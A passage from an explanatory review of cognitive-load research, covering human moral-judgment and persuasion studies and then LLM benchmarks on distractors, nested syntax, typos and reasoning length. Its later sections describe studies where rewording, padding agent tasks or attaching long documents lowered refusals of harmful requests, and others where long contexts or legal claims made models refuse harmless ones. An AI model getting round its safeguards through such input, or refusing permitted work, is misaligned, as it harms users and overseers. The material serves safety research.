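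Their first study can't distinguish a change in moral thinking from a simpler explanation, a greater readiness to say yes. The students also answered dilemmas in which a friend was about to make the sacrifice and they could step in. Here the utilitarian answer was "no, I would not stop my friend", and load made no significant difference to it (70% against 75%). Across both kinds of question, the share of "yes" answers, whichever outcome they led to, rose from 41% under light load to about half under heavy load. The interaction test that Zheng and colleagues report is arithmetically a test of this rise.

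Their second study is harder to explain in this way. In it, 98 students considered sacrificing a family member to save a larger group, and mental load raised the share who accepted the sacrifice from 34% to 50%. The increase was similar whether accepting meant answering "yes" or "no".

The best overall evidence comes from a 2024 meta-analysis of 68 studies with 14,003 participants. The studies tried to change how much people deliberated, using mental load, time limits, exhausting tasks beforehand, and instructions or exercises meant to encourage reflection. Overall, the conditions that favored deliberation produced slightly more utilitarian answers, by 0.06 standard deviations (95% CI 0.00 to 0.12, p = 0.057). An effect of that size would turn an even split into roughly 52 to 48. None of the four methods had a significant effect by itself, and in studies that combined several methods, the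 conditions that favored deliberation produced slightly fewer utilitarian answers.

Defenders of the theory could reply that many of these studies used the wrong dilemmas, since Greene recommends "personal" ones such as the footbridge, but the effect was even smaller (0.03) in studies that used only personal dilemmas. They could also reply that the tasks may have failed to change how people thought. The effect was 0.11 and significant in studies that confirmed their method had worked. This is the most favorable result for the theory here, but it was not reliably different from the effect in the other studies. If defenders instead dismissed the dilemmas as a bad measure or the studies as poor quality, they would also have to give up most of the evidence for the theory.

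Publication bias may account for what little effect there is, since small studies with results against the theory seem to be missing from the journals. One standard correction reduces the overall effect to −0.02, and another makes it −0.11, though that method tends to overcorrect. In an unpublished master's thesis, Houston (2010) ran four online experiments and concluded that such tasks leave utilitarian judgment intact. A well-known 2012 experiment instead encouraged people to reflect. Those who first solved the Cognitive Reflection Test gave more utilitarian answers, but FORRT's *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment* lists two replications, both of which failed.

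### Why a utilitarian answer is not a measure of care

Even a large and reliable effect on how people answer these dilemmas would not show whether load makes them careless about harm. Someone can think hard about the footbridge and conclude that pushing the man would be murder, or agree to push him with hardly any thought.

Quinlan and Cohen list what researchers must assume to infer someone's reasoning from their answer: that people reason only about consequences or only about rules, that each kind of reasoning always leads to the same choice, and that nobody makes mistakes. If any of these assumptions is false, an even split between the two answers could come from people guessing.

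Direct evidence shows that people also reach utilitarian answers in other ways. Quinlan and Cohen describe six patients with damage to a part of the frontal lobes involved in emotion, who were more willing than healthy people to accept personal sacrifices such as pushing the man. *Reduced empathic concern leads to utilitarian moral judgments in trait alexithymia*, which concerns people who have trouble identifying their own feelings, describes two ways to reach a utilitarian answer. One is deliberation, and the other is caring less about the victim, which few of us would call careful.

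Ordinary dilemmas also lack the comparison that a measure of discrimination needs. In every one of them, the harmful act saves more people than it hurts. Some researchers add matched dilemmas in which the act does more harm than it prevents, and then use a method called process dissociation. Let R₁ be the share of people who reject the act when it does more harm than good, and R₂ the share who reject it when it does more good than harm. The method gives two numbers:

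U = R₁ − R₂

D = R₂ / (1 − U)

U measures how much the consequences affect people's answers, and D measures their resistance to doing harm when consequences do not settle the matter. If people reject 80% of the pointless harms and 50% of the useful ones, U is 0.30 and D is 0.71. If load lowers those rates to 70% and 40%, people give more utilitarian answers to the ordinary dilemmas. D falls to 0.57, but U is still 0.30, so they are just as sensitive to consequences as before. The same pattern appears when a model's threshold moves and it refuses fewer requests of every kind.

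Twelve of the studies in the 2024 meta-analysis, with 2,577 people, measured U, the extent to which people take account of consequences. Conditions that favored deliberation raised U by 0.11 standard deviations, but the interval, −0.01 to 0.23, includes zero. This is at most weak evidence that people take more account of consequences when they have time and attention. Quinlan and Cohen object that the method used to measure U still assumes that reasoning about consequences never goes wrong once it starts.

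*Cognitive Load Can Reduce Reason-Giving in a Moral Dumbfounding Task* reports a more direct approach, a pre-registered study that asked 1,686 people for their reasons. "Dumbfounding" means defending a moral judgment without being able to give reasons for it. People under mental load were less likely to offer reasons, as the researchers had predicted. This is some of the better evidence that load interferes with moral thinking, but people may have reached their judgments before they looked for reasons. In that case, load interfered with how they justified their judgments but didn't change the judgments themselves.

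### Does distraction make people say yes?

None of the dilemmas involves a request. A few older lines of research do, but they concern belief and compliance more than harm.

Charity experiments are the plainest test because people either give the money or keep it. Tinghög and colleagues gave participants four such choices. Students under mental load gave to charity 61.5% of the time, compared with 63.1% for the others, and time pressure made just as little difference. Kessler and Meier (2014) had found that load had a large effect on giving, but they couldn't reproduce it with the same procedure and participant pool. They suspected that the order of tasks in the session explained the discrepancy. According to Tinghög and colleagues, load reduced giving when the charity task came early and increased it when the task came late.

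Confusing wording has had more consistent effects. In 1999, Barbara Davis and Eric Knowles reported that people who heard an oddly worded offer, followed by a positive remark about it, were nearly twice as likely to buy from a charity seller at the door. The odd wording did not help without the remark. In a 2009 meta-analysis of such studies, Christopher Carpenter and Franklin Boster found higher compliance overall. The usual explanation is that confusion interrupts people's objections. But the studies mostly involved small purchases and favors, where little was at stake, and higher compliance does not show that people became worse at telling good requests from bad ones.

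Difficult wording can also put people off. Daniel Oppenheimer reported in 2006 that readers were less inclined to admit applicants to graduate school when he had replaced words in their essays with needlessly long ones. Readers judged people who wrote this way to be less intelligent. A hard-to-read font had a similar effect, but an obviously faint printout did not, presumably because readers blamed the printer. Difficulty may have counted against the request here and for it at the door because Oppenheimer's readers had time to form an opinion of the writer, whereas a householder has to answer on the spot.

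Daniel Gilbert and colleagues proposed a more general reason why busy people might accept what they are told. They argued that people at first believe a statement when they understand it, and that rejecting it takes a further step that distraction can prevent. In their 1990 experiments, people learned made-up statements and then found out whether each was true or false. Interrupting people at that moment led them to later remember more of the false statements as true, but not more of the true ones as false.

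A 1993 follow-up tested this with prison sentencing, which is close to a judgment of harm. Participants read crime reports with false statements marked in red, then recommended sentences. Some had to watch for particular digits while they read. These distracted readers recommended about eleven years when the false statements made the crime sound worse and about six when they made it sound milder. Undistracted readers recommended about seven and six years, respectively. So distraction made people harsher or more lenient depending on which false statements they had failed to reject.

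Later researchers have questioned how much distraction matters. Uri Hasson and colleagues found in 2005 that interruption did not produce this error when it was useful to know that a statement was false. Myrto Pantazi and colleagues reported in 2018 that false statements about crimes also influenced people who were not distracted. If that is right, people are credulous even without distraction, and distraction adds less to their credulity than Gilbert thought.

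A 1976 experiment by Richard Petty, Gary Wells and Timothy Brock best separates discrimination from general willingness. Students listened to a message about tuition fees while keeping track of flashes on a screen. Some heard arguments that were easy to rebut and others heard strong ones. More distraction made the weak message more persuasive and the strong message less so. The distracted students therefore responded less to the quality of the arguments, which is consistent with a fall in discrimination. If distraction had only made them more agreeable, both messages should have become more persuasive.

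Replications of a closely related result are encouraging. The theory that Petty and John Cacioppo built on this work also predicts that argument quality matters more to people who enjoy thinking. Many Labs 3, from the same series as Many Labs 2, did not find this effect in 2016, but Petty's group then found it with a revised procedure. Independent researchers confirmed it in 2017 with 1,219 people at nine sites, although the effect was much smaller. These experiments compared people who differ in how much they like to think and did not distract anyone, so they support the reasoning behind the 1976 result more than the result itself.

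## How well do models handle tangled, scrambled or padded text?

Arithmetic, puzzles and reading comprehension have right answers, so the effect of difficult text on a language model is easier to see in these tasks than in judgments of harm. Researchers can also use them to test directly whether extraneous load makes a model use the information in a short prompt less accurately.

### One problem, presented five ways

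Gupta, Liu and Zou (2026), in *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models*, built a test called CogLoadBench out of matched versions of the same puzzles. There are three kinds of puzzle:

- Mathematics: Julia has some tarts, gives some away, gets some back and loses a few. How many does she have now?
- Context: one invented substance turns into another, five times over. Which one did the chain start with?
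- Analogy: "nevada : ho" goes with "las vegas : !ho", so the rule is to add an exclamation mark in front. What does the same rule do to a new code?

Most prompts contain several puzzles, usually ten for mathematics and context and five for analogy. The prompt ends with one question repeated and an instruction to answer only that one, so the other puzzles are distractors.

The researchers varied the number of distractors, how closely they resembled the target puzzle, whether the model had a second task to do, the order of the lines, and whether the model had to infer a detail that the plain version stated. They tested five small open models, with 4 to 14 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Each model answered 200 puzzles in each condition, and the table gives the average percentage correct.

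| Change in presentation | Mathematics | Context | Analogy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One puzzle → 20 puzzles | 89.3 → 86.8 | 93.3 → 90.8 | 75.5 → 38.3 |
| Dissimilar → similar distractors | 87.8 → 79.7 | 93.8 → 97.8 | 52.3 → 21.0 |
| No second task → counting the word "the" | 88.3 → 82.2 | 97.2 → 94.8 | 45.0 → 40.8 |
| Lines in order → lines scrambled across puzzles | 89.5 → 55.1 | 97.9 → 83.7 | 49.7 → 18.5 |
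| Everything stated → one detail to infer | 88.9 → 81.0 | 91.3 → 54.4 | 48.6 → 37.3 |

Adding nineteen math problems lowered the models' scores by 2.5 points, while scrambling the lines of ten problems lowered them by 34.4. The scrambled prompt contains the same lines as the ordered one, so length can't explain the drop. This comparison is the best evidence Gupta and colleagues have for their conclusion that load depends on more than length.

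The scrambled math problems are simple in principle. In the published examples, the amounts only go up or down by fixed numbers, so a person with a pencil could pick out the lines about Julia and add them up in any order. But the models lost 13.2 points even when the researchers shuffled lines only within each problem.

Having to infer a detail lowered accuracy most in the context puzzles, where it fell by 36.9 points when "the latter" replaced the name of one substance. It is less clear that this condition changes only the presentation. The harder version of the analogies hides the answers to all but one of the worked examples, which removes evidence. In the math problems, "the first person mentioned" replaces a name, and a model given ten problems could reasonably take that to mean the first person in the whole prompt. Gupta and colleagues consider the answers unambiguous, but some of these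 errors may be sensible misreadings.

Distractors hurt accuracy most when they competed with the target. Each extra analogy suggests another possible rule, whereas an extra story about someone else's stickers is easy to ignore. The prompt lists three possible rules, so random guessing would be right about a third of the time. With similar distractors, the models were right only 21.0% of the time, so they were being drawn to a wrong answer, probably the rule in the neighboring puzzles, rather than running out of capacity and guessing.

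A model can also handle one kind of load well and another badly. The score of Qwen3-14B, the largest of the five models, barely changed when the number of math problems rose from one to 50 (92.5% to 91.0%), but scrambling lowered it from 98.0% to 65.0%. All these prompts asked for only a brief explanation with the answer, so the results may not apply to models that reason at length before answering.

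### Fifty passages from other people's contracts

Gupta and colleagues also gave realistic documents to two open models (Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B) and two commercial models from 2025 (GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5). For one set of questions, the models had to find a clause in a legal contract. The researchers scored each answer from 0 to 100 by its overlap with the correct wording.

With only the relevant passage in the prompt, GPT-5 scored 68.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 78.0. Adding 49 random passages from other contracts lowered their scores to 40.8 and 53.6. The relevant passages were about 100 words long. If the others were similar, the full prompt had about 5,000 words, far fewer than GPT-5 can take. The scores therefore fell because the models had trouble finding and using the right passage, not because the prompt was too long to fit.

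Ambiguity may explain some of the drop, because a passage from another contract can also contain a plausible answer to the question. But when the researchers chose distractors that resembled the target, they left out the passages most likely to cause this ambiguity, and the scores fell further, to 29.1 and 40.5. Random distractors alone lowered these stronger models' scores much more than 19 extra math problems lowered the small models' scores, probably because contract clauses look so alike.

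### Can a model's activations reveal load?

Accuracy shows that a model failed but not whether the task or its presentation caused the failure. Gupta and colleagues therefore developed the Extraneous Load Score. They compute it before the model writes anything, using the model's activations, which are the numbers each layer produces as it processes the prompt.

A small neural network, trained separately for each model, computes the score, a number between 0 and 1, from 30 measurements of these activations. The measurements cover how large the activations are, how evenly they are spread, how much they change from layer to layer, and how similar the model's representations of the background and the question are. None directly measures prompt length. The network learns from matched pairs of prompts, with the easier presentation labeled 0 and the harder one labeled 1.

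The researchers then tested the score on puzzles that were not used in training. They measured its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen high-load prompt scores above a randomly chosen low-load one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Unsurprisingly, prompt length identifies extra distractors perfectly. On the other four factors, length averaged an AUC of 0.565, compared with 0.907 for the new score. The new score was almost perfect on scrambling and second tasks but reached only 0.705 when the model had to infer a detail.

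The score also hardly changed when problems were harder but presented the same way. Harder analogies lowered accuracy by 56.6 points but moved the score by only about 6% of the usual gap between low and high load, and in the wrong direction. So the score does not simply detect prompts that the model will get wrong.

It is less clear what the score does detect. A prompt with a second task contains an extra instruction, and a classifier could learn to recognize that instruction without measuring any strain. The researchers tested whether the score works on a factor left out of its training. It did well on extra distractors and fairly well on scrambling (0.754), but was close to chance on similar distractors (0.579), second tasks (0.458) and details to infer (0.470). A general signal of overload should have worked on those too. Adding four matched pairs from the missing factor raised the average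 from 0.650 to 0.850. The 30 measurements are therefore useful, but mostly for recognizing kinds of load that the classifier already has examples of.

Another problem is that the training labels count similar distractors as high load for every kind of puzzle, although models did better with them on the context puzzles. Gupta and colleagues partly address this with a second version of the score, fitted to actual losses in accuracy. Given two ways of presenting a puzzle, it correctly predicted which would reduce accuracy more 86.8% of the time, compared with 70.6% for the original score.

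They also tried to reduce load by "steering", which means changing a model's activations while it runs. They found the direction in which the activations shift as predicted load rises, then weakened the activations along that direction. Across 12 tests on contracts and scientific papers, this raised scores by an average of 0.42 points on the 100-point scale, while steering in a random direction lowered them by 0.03. Nine of the 12 results were gains, but only one gain was more than twice its standard error. Extra documents had lowered scores by more than 20 points on average, so steering recovered very little of the loss.

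No test of the load score involved harmful requests, refusals, nested syntax, jargon or spelling errors. Even a reliable score would only measure how awkward a prompt was to process. Anyone who wanted to use it as a safeguard would have to show separately that awkward prompts lead to worse decisions about harm.

### The bicycle that the car that the truck hit bumped

CogLoadBench rearranges and adds material but does not make individual sentences grammatically difficult. For that, Madhusudan, Chen and Emami (2025), in *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model*, used sentences with clauses nested inside one another, like this one:

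"The bicycle that the car that the truck hit bumped fell over."

The nouns come first and their verbs follow in reverse order, so the last noun goes with the first verb. The truck hit the car, the car bumped the bicycle, and the bicycle fell over. This sentence has two nested clauses, and the researchers wrote others with up to six. They asked 9,720 questions about 360 sentences. Easy questions were about what the car did or who hit it, and hard ones were about the series of events that led to the bicycle's fall.

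DeepSeek-V3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash first answered without reasoning beforehand. Their accuracy was around 80% with one nested clause and fell steadily to between 24% and 52% with six.

This fall is partly due to longer stories, since each extra clause adds a character and an event as well as more tangled grammar. The benchmark has no plain version of the stories ("The truck hit the car. The car bumped the bicycle. The bicycle fell over.") for comparison, so its results don't show how much of the fall comes from the nesting.

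The researchers controlled for plausibility. Half the sentences have the same grammar as the rest but describe unlikely events, such as "The bicycle that the airplane that the train pedaled past whistled at taxied." Readers can work out from the grammar that the bicycle taxied, but if they go by what usually happens, they will expect the airplane to have taxied.

On the easy questions, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's accuracy fell as sentences gained nested clauses, and it fell much further for implausible sentences. With one nested clause, the model got 99.2% right for plausible sentences and 95.4% for implausible ones. With six, it got 80.9% right for plausible sentences and 43.0% for implausible ones. It had apparently been using the likely meaning to make up for grammar it could no longer follow. A test with only plausible sentences would have made it seem much better at reading than it was.

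Plausibility did not always help. On questions about the consequences of a character's actions, the three models averaged 14.8% for plausible sentences and 20.4% for implausible ones. Madhusudan and colleagues think familiar associations led the models to give a likely consequence instead of the one in the sentence.

Reasoning in writing before answering recovered much of the lost accuracy. Turning on Claude's thinking mode raised accuracy from 18.0% to 58.8% on the hard questions about plausible sentences with six nested clauses, and from 43.0% to 91.9% on the easy questions about implausible sentences.

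Thinking sometimes lowered accuracy on simpler questions. For implausible sentences with one nested clause, Claude's accuracy on the medium questions fell from 95.0% to 82.5% with thinking. Those questions can be as basic as how many characters a sentence mentions, and in some traces a model found the right number and then rejected it. A model can also write out its reasoning and still guess from plausibility. In one trace, Gemini chose a verb because it made sense with "bicycle", although the grammar pointed to a different one.

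Madhusudan and colleagues also tested 24 people on sentences with up to four nested clauses. For plausible sentences, their accuracy was 83%, 67%, 39% and then 72% as the nesting deepened. This pattern is weak evidence because each figure comes from three people answering questions about a single sentence.

### Typing errors do more damage than filler

Filler words seem to barely reduce models' accuracy. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested four open models on four sets of questions. They compared filler such as "um" and "you know" with two kinds of typing error, a wrong neighboring key ("expkains") and two swapped letters ("meltde"), each affecting about one word in ten. One model, Qwen3.5-9B, solved 84.5% of a set of school math problems in clean text, 84.0% with filler, 70.6% with wrong keys and 56.9% with swapped letters.

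Zhu and colleagues blame the way models divide text into tokens. A misspelled word often breaks into unusual fragments, which take up a disproportionate share of the model's "attention", the weighting that determines how much each token influences the processing of the others. Fragmentation can't be the full explanation, because in one of their tests, errors typical of scanning software broke words into even more fragments but had little effect on accuracy. The researchers attribute this to those fragments being familiar.

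Where a typing error falls matters more than how distracting it is. When the researchers swapped letters in the part of a math problem that the model needed, accuracy fell by 21.0 points. When they did so in an irrelevant sentence of the same length, it fell by 2.5, which could be chance. Typing errors that changed a number turned a correct answer into a wrong one 77% of the time, compared with 33% for other errors. Swapping the digits of 48 gives 84, which changes the problem itself. Ordinary misspellings probably also do damage, given the 33% rate, but tests with altered numbers exaggerate how much of the damage comes from disfluency.

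Reasoning did not protect against these errors as it had against nested clauses. Zhu and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4, a 2026 model, with reasoning off and on. Wrong keys lowered its average accuracy from 90.8% to 81.5% without reasoning and from 90.5% to 75.8% with it. They suggest that a long chain of reasoning carries an early misreading through more steps. The difference between the two modes is uncertain because each set had only 100 questions, and on one of the four sets reasoning reduced the loss. Still, there is no sign that reasoning solves the problem. Typing errors, unlike nested clauses, may destroy information that no amount of reasoning can recover.

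### Do models think longer when text is harder?

Disfluency theory predicted that people would notice when text was hard to read and respond with more effort. The closest equivalent for a model is a longer reasoning trace. Zhu and colleagues measured GPT-5.4's accuracy but not the length of its reasoning, so their experiment can't show whether typing errors made it reason for longer.

The best evidence comes from *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), a study of the reasoning traces of DeepSeek-R1. It used garden-path sentences, which lead the reader toward a wrong interpretation, such as "While the secretary typed the memo neared completion." Most readers first assume the secretary typed the memo, then reach "neared" and have to start again. A comma after "typed" would prevent this, as would changing the order to "The memo neared completion while the secretary typed." In either order, the question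 was whether the secretary typed the memo, and the correct answer is "not necessarily".

The researchers gave DeepSeek-R1 114 such pairs and repeated the experiment five times. For most pairs, the trace for the garden-path version was about 200 to 300 tokens longer. Since both versions ask for the same information in almost the same words, the model seems to write more when the syntax is awkward.

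Its traces were also longer for the items that people more often got wrong in an earlier experiment, where they had five seconds to answer. The correlation between trace length and human accuracy was −0.54 for the garden-path sentences and −0.60 for the plain versions, so misleading syntax can't be the only reason. Some questions are probably harder than others.

A second experiment found a much larger difference. It used sentences such as "More girls graduated from high school last year than John did", which sounds fine until the reader tries to work out what it compares. DeepSeek-R1 wrote over 1,000 tokens more about these than about matched sentences that made sense. This is weaker evidence about disfluency, because these sentences have no coherent meaning to recover, so they are difficult in content as well as wording.

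The researchers warn against treating long traces as human-like thought. In the second experiment, many traces for the ordinary control sentences ran to about 1,000 tokens, and another cluster ran to about 3,000, for questions as simple as who graduated from high school. The model often reached an answer and kept going, sometimes repeating whole phrases. Repetition was more common for the difficult sentences, so it probably explains some of the extra length of those traces, and a token count cannot distinguish repetition from checking an answer.

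Later studies have the same difficulty. In *Pseudowords as probes* (2026), OpenAI's o4-mini used more reasoning tokens on made-up words that people took longer to judge. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models generally write longer reasoning traces for harder problems, but longer traces do not guarantee better answers.

In *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, Wang (2026) compared successful and failed attempts at the same problems, using existing data from people and six reasoning models. On visual puzzles, people and models tended to spend longer on the same items. But people's successful attempts lasted about 27% longer than their failed attempts at the same puzzle, while models tended to produce longer traces when they failed. A test of intuitive reasoning showed a similar pattern, but a test of logical relations gave mixed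 results. Each model tried each problem only once, so the comparison for models is partly between wordy models and concise ones. The problems also varied in difficulty, not wording. The results are still a good reason not to take a long trace as a sign of careful reasoning.

More text in the prompt can even lead to less reasoning about each question. *Batch Prompting Suppresses Overthinking Reasoning Under Constraint* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1's reasoning fell from 2,973 tokens per question to 689 when researchers put 15 questions into one prompt. In total, the model still wrote about three and a half times as much as for a single question. Accuracy hardly changed, which means much of the reasoning it dropped had not been helping.

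## Does overloaded input change which requests models refuse?

Extra or tangled text makes models worse at puzzles and contract questions, but we can't infer from this whether they will refuse more or less often. A model that loses track of a prompt might overlook the harm in a request, or it might decline a request that it would normally answer. Most published tests count refusals of only harmful or only harmless requests, but both are needed to calculate d′ (how well a model distinguishes harmful from harmless requests) or c (its overall bias toward refusing or answering).

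### Why attack results can't measure the effect

Researchers who try to get past models' safeguards generally report fewer refusals when they overload the input. These results matter for security, because a determined person needs to succeed only once. But they are little evidence of how much overloading changes refusals on average, because the researchers revise their wording until it works and report the versions that did.

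Repeated attempts alone can make a small effect look large. If a model answers a harmful request 5% of the time, someone who asks ten times has a 40% chance of getting at least one answer. In *Mood Matters*, Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) put 100 harmful requests into eight grammatical forms and sent each version to 16 open models ten times. They counted a request as successful if any of the ten tries worked. Whichever form succeeded most often had a success rate 15 to 71 percentage points higher than commands, depending on the model. For Gemma-2 2B, a smaller model they also tested, the gap was 60 points with ten tries but only 24 when the model gave a single answer, always choosing the most likely next token.

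Attackers tend to change several features of a request at once. A rewritten request may be longer, more technical and less explicit about its purpose, and any of these changes could explain why a model answers it. Researchers seldom rewrite harmless requests in the same ways for comparison. *SORRY-Bench* (2024), for example, includes 20 variations in wording but scores only unsafe requests.

Developers' own tests can have a selection problem too. In its system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI says it built one set of tests around cases its existing models did not yet handle well, and warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary use. Results from long conversations are also hard to interpret. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) reports that models become less safe as a hostile user persists, but does not attribute this to the accumulated text alone.

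### One model, eight grammatical forms

Klerings and colleagues published Gemma-2 2B's refusals of 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on similar topics, in each of the eight forms, which is enough to calculate d′ and c. The table uses the same correction for extreme rates as Gupta and Tanwisuth.

| Wording | Harmful refused | Harmless refused | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commands | 100% | 25% | 3.25 | −0.96 |
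| Seven other forms combined | 86% | 15% | 2.10 | −0.03 |

The model refused fewer requests of both kinds when they were not commands, so its threshold clearly moved. It may also have become worse at telling the two kinds apart, but the evidence for that is weaker because the d′ for commands depends heavily on the model having refused all 100 harmful commands. If it had answered two of them, d′ would have been 2.63, and the remaining gap could be due to chance. H may also be slightly too high, because Klerings and colleagues counted a harmful request as answered only if the reply was harmful.

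Most of the seven other forms, such as a question in the past tense, are no harder to read than a command. Wording can therefore greatly change how often models refuse without making a request much harder to read, so a fall in refusals after a rewrite is not by itself evidence of overload.

### Padding an agent's task

Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025), in *When Refusals Fail*, directly varied the amount of text given to AI agents, which are models that carry out a task in steps using tools such as a search engine. They used 44 tasks from AgentHarm, a benchmark with simulated tools, covering eight kinds of misuse such as fraud and disinformation, and added harmless tasks for comparison. Every task came with detailed instructions and a hint about which tool to use first, so that the agents would have little trouble when the input had no padding.

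The researchers then added up to 200,000 tokens of one of four kinds of padding:

- random tokens
- fiction unrelated to the task
- encyclopedia articles and textbook passages on related topics
- descriptions of other tasks, which the agent was told to ignore

They placed the padding either before or after the task. The table gives the results for random tokens placed after it.

| Model | Refusals of harmful tasks | Performance on harmless tasks |
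|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | Rose from about 5% to nearly 40% | Fell from 80% to 40% |
| Grok 4 Fast | Fell from about 80% | Fell to zero |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Fell slightly, then jumped near the model's input limit | Fell by 10 points |
| GPT-5 | Stayed very high | Stable up to 10,000 tokens, the longest padding tested |

The paper gives inconsistent final refusal rates for Grok 4 Fast. The abstract reports about 10%, but the results section describes the rate as half the original, which would be about 40%. Either would be a large fall, but the gap between them is about 13 of the 44 tasks, too many to be a rounding error.

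The results on harmless tasks make it doubtful that padding made GPT-4.1-nano more careful or Grok 4 Fast less careful. GPT-4.1-nano's performance on those tasks halved, so padding was interfering with much more than its judgment of harm. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of the extra refusals. With 800,000 tokens of padding, GPT-4.1-nano refused less often than with 200,000, but its performance continued to fall.

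Grok 4 Fast's performance collapsed between 50,000 and 100,000 tokens of context on both harmful and harmless tasks. By 200,000 tokens, it refused fewer harmful tasks but could no longer complete even the harmless ones. An agent that has lost track of its task may miss a reason to refuse, but may also be unable to carry out the harmful request.

Hadeliya and colleagues show refusals of harmless tasks only on a graph, which is not precise enough for calculating d′ or c. The exact figures could change the conclusion. Suppose GPT-4.1-nano at first refused 2% of harmless tasks. If that rate stayed at 2% while refusals of harmful tasks rose from 5% to 40%, d′ would have risen from 0.4 to 1.8, a gain in discrimination. If refusals of harmless tasks instead rose to 25%, d′ would still be 0.4 and only the threshold for refusing would have changed.

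The kind of padding mattered as well as the amount. GPT-4.1-nano did best on harmful tasks when the padding was fiction, followed by related articles, random tokens, and descriptions of other tasks. This fits the CogLoadBench results, in which distractors did the most damage when they competed with the target. Padding after the task hurt performance more than padding before it. Hadeliya and colleagues suggest that this is because the agent then has to follow instructions far back in its input.

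Agents occasionally refused only after they had started using their tools. These late refusals made up a larger share of Grok 4 Fast's refusals when the padding was long. They count as successes in a refusal rate, even though the agent may already have gathered information for the harmful task.

Some of the differences between models may come from how the researchers measured refusals. GPT-5 often refused by offering a harmless alternative. The model used to detect refusals repeatedly missed these responses, so the researchers used a different judge and stricter instructions for GPT-5. The companies that provided access to the models may also have added their own safety filters.

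### Declining to answer when nothing is harmful

Models can decline more often in long contexts, even when the request is harmless. Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, generated a description of an imaginary universe with thousands of solar systems, guilds and creatures. One kind of question contained a mistake that the model could correct from the text, such as asking whether a star was 500 thousand kilometers wide when the text gave 412 thousand.

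Claude Haiku 4.5 declined none of these questions when the text was about 2,000 tokens long, but 90% at 128,000. Claude Sonnet 5 went from 15% at 2,000 tokens to 79% at 512,000, and Gemini 3.5 Flash from under 1% to 25%. The rise was uneven. Sonnet 5, for example, declined only 6% at 16,000 tokens. To check the rise, Eliav asked a fixed set of questions at every length, and the models still declined more as the text got longer.

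Other questions asked for facts that the text did not contain, so a careful model should decline them. None of the five models Eliav tested made up an answer at any length. Haiku did as well on these questions at 128,000 tokens as at 2,000, but its record at the longer length is weak evidence that it could tell the two kinds of question apart, because it was also declining nearly everything in the other set.

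A test that uses only harmful requests has the same weakness. If a model replies that it has too little information, a judge may count the reply as a refusal, which would make the model appear safer. Some of GPT-4.1-nano's extra refusals may be replies like this, though Eliav did not test that model.

### Long documents about dangerous subjects

*LongSafety* (Lu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models on 1,543 risky instructions, each paired with a document on the same subject. The documents averaged 5,424 words. Every model gave fewer safe responses with the document than with the instruction alone. The share of safe responses fell from 73.7% to 40.4% for GPT-4o, from 89.9% to 77.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, and from 74.2% to 13.4% for Llama-3.1-8B.

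Part of each fall comes from stricter scoring of the long version. Lu and colleagues tested it once with the instruction before the document and once with the instruction after, and counted the case as safe only if both responses were safe. The short version needed only one safe response. A model that responded safely 70% of the time, independently each time, would score 70% on the short version and 49% on the long one even if length had no effect.

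The two versions also aren't always the same request, because an instruction to summarize or rewrite a text means little without that text. Workers wrote three instructions for each document, and the researchers kept the one most likely to cause trouble. This is a sensible way to find weaknesses, but it makes the benchmark a poor measure of how often they appear in ordinary use.

Two smaller experiments help separate the effects of content and length. The first used 400 instructions and compared random words, unrelated documents and the original documents, all of matching length. The four models tested were least safe with the original documents. The second used 200 instructions and varied the length of the documents. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini became much less safe when the researchers added the 500 or so most relevant words, then hardly changed as the documents grew. Five hundred words should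 not overload either model, so the subject of the text seems to affect their safety more than its length does.

The two Llama 3.1 models did become steadily less safe as documents grew longer. The researchers added the most relevant paragraphs first, so the text added at each step was less relevant. That makes length a more plausible cause of Llama's decline in safety, although the longer documents still contained more dangerous material.

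LongSafety has no harmless instructions, so its results can't be used to calculate d′ or c. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tests 15 models on contexts of up to 64,000 tokens, but in its main task the models also have to infer the harmful aim from scattered information, so length is not the only difficulty.

### Formal claims can raise refusals

Adding context to a request can also make models refuse more. Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More*, gave four small open models 1,000 harmless questions about sensitive subjects such as violence and crime. They repeated the questions with an opening statement that the user was either a defense lawyer or legal counsel for a national supreme court. The table shows the percentage of English questions that each model refused.

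| Model | No statement | Defense lawyer | Supreme court counsel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7% | 11% | 13% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 11% | 15% | 22% |
| Apertus 8B | 6% | 14% | 12% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 2% | 4% | 3% |

For the first three models, the statement multiplied refusals by 1.4 to 2.6. The abstract's range of 2 to 20 times is a misleading description of these English averages. The largest increase in any language was for Apertus in French, where its refusal rate rose from 1.4% to 25.1%. In German, its rate rose only from 1.9% to 3.5%. Llama refused about half the questions in both French and German when the user claimed to work for a court.

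The effect also appeared with real legal text. Kucherenko and colleagues asked the models to extract key information from 1,652 paragraphs of Swiss Federal Supreme Court judgments. In English, the court statement raised Llama's refusals from 19% to 69%. Gemma and Qwen, however, refused almost none of the paragraphs with or without the statement.

To find out whether particular words were responsible, the researchers paraphrased both statements, keeping the length and style similar, and tested the paraphrases on the group of 200 questions most prone to refusal. Llama's refusals barely changed, at 11 against 12 for the lawyer statement and 15 against 16 for the court statement. So Llama seems to have responded to something the original statements and their paraphrases had in common.

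The wording mattered more for Apertus. It refused 34 questions with the original lawyer statement and 57 with the paraphrase, a difference of 11.5 percentage points. That is larger than the average effect of claiming to be a lawyer. The effect had the same direction with both wordings, but its size changed.

These paraphrases also don't show whether the models reacted to legal authority or just to a formal introduction, since both versions had one. Testing a statement of the same length and style from someone without legal authority, such as a gardener at a national botanical garden, would help to distinguish these explanations.

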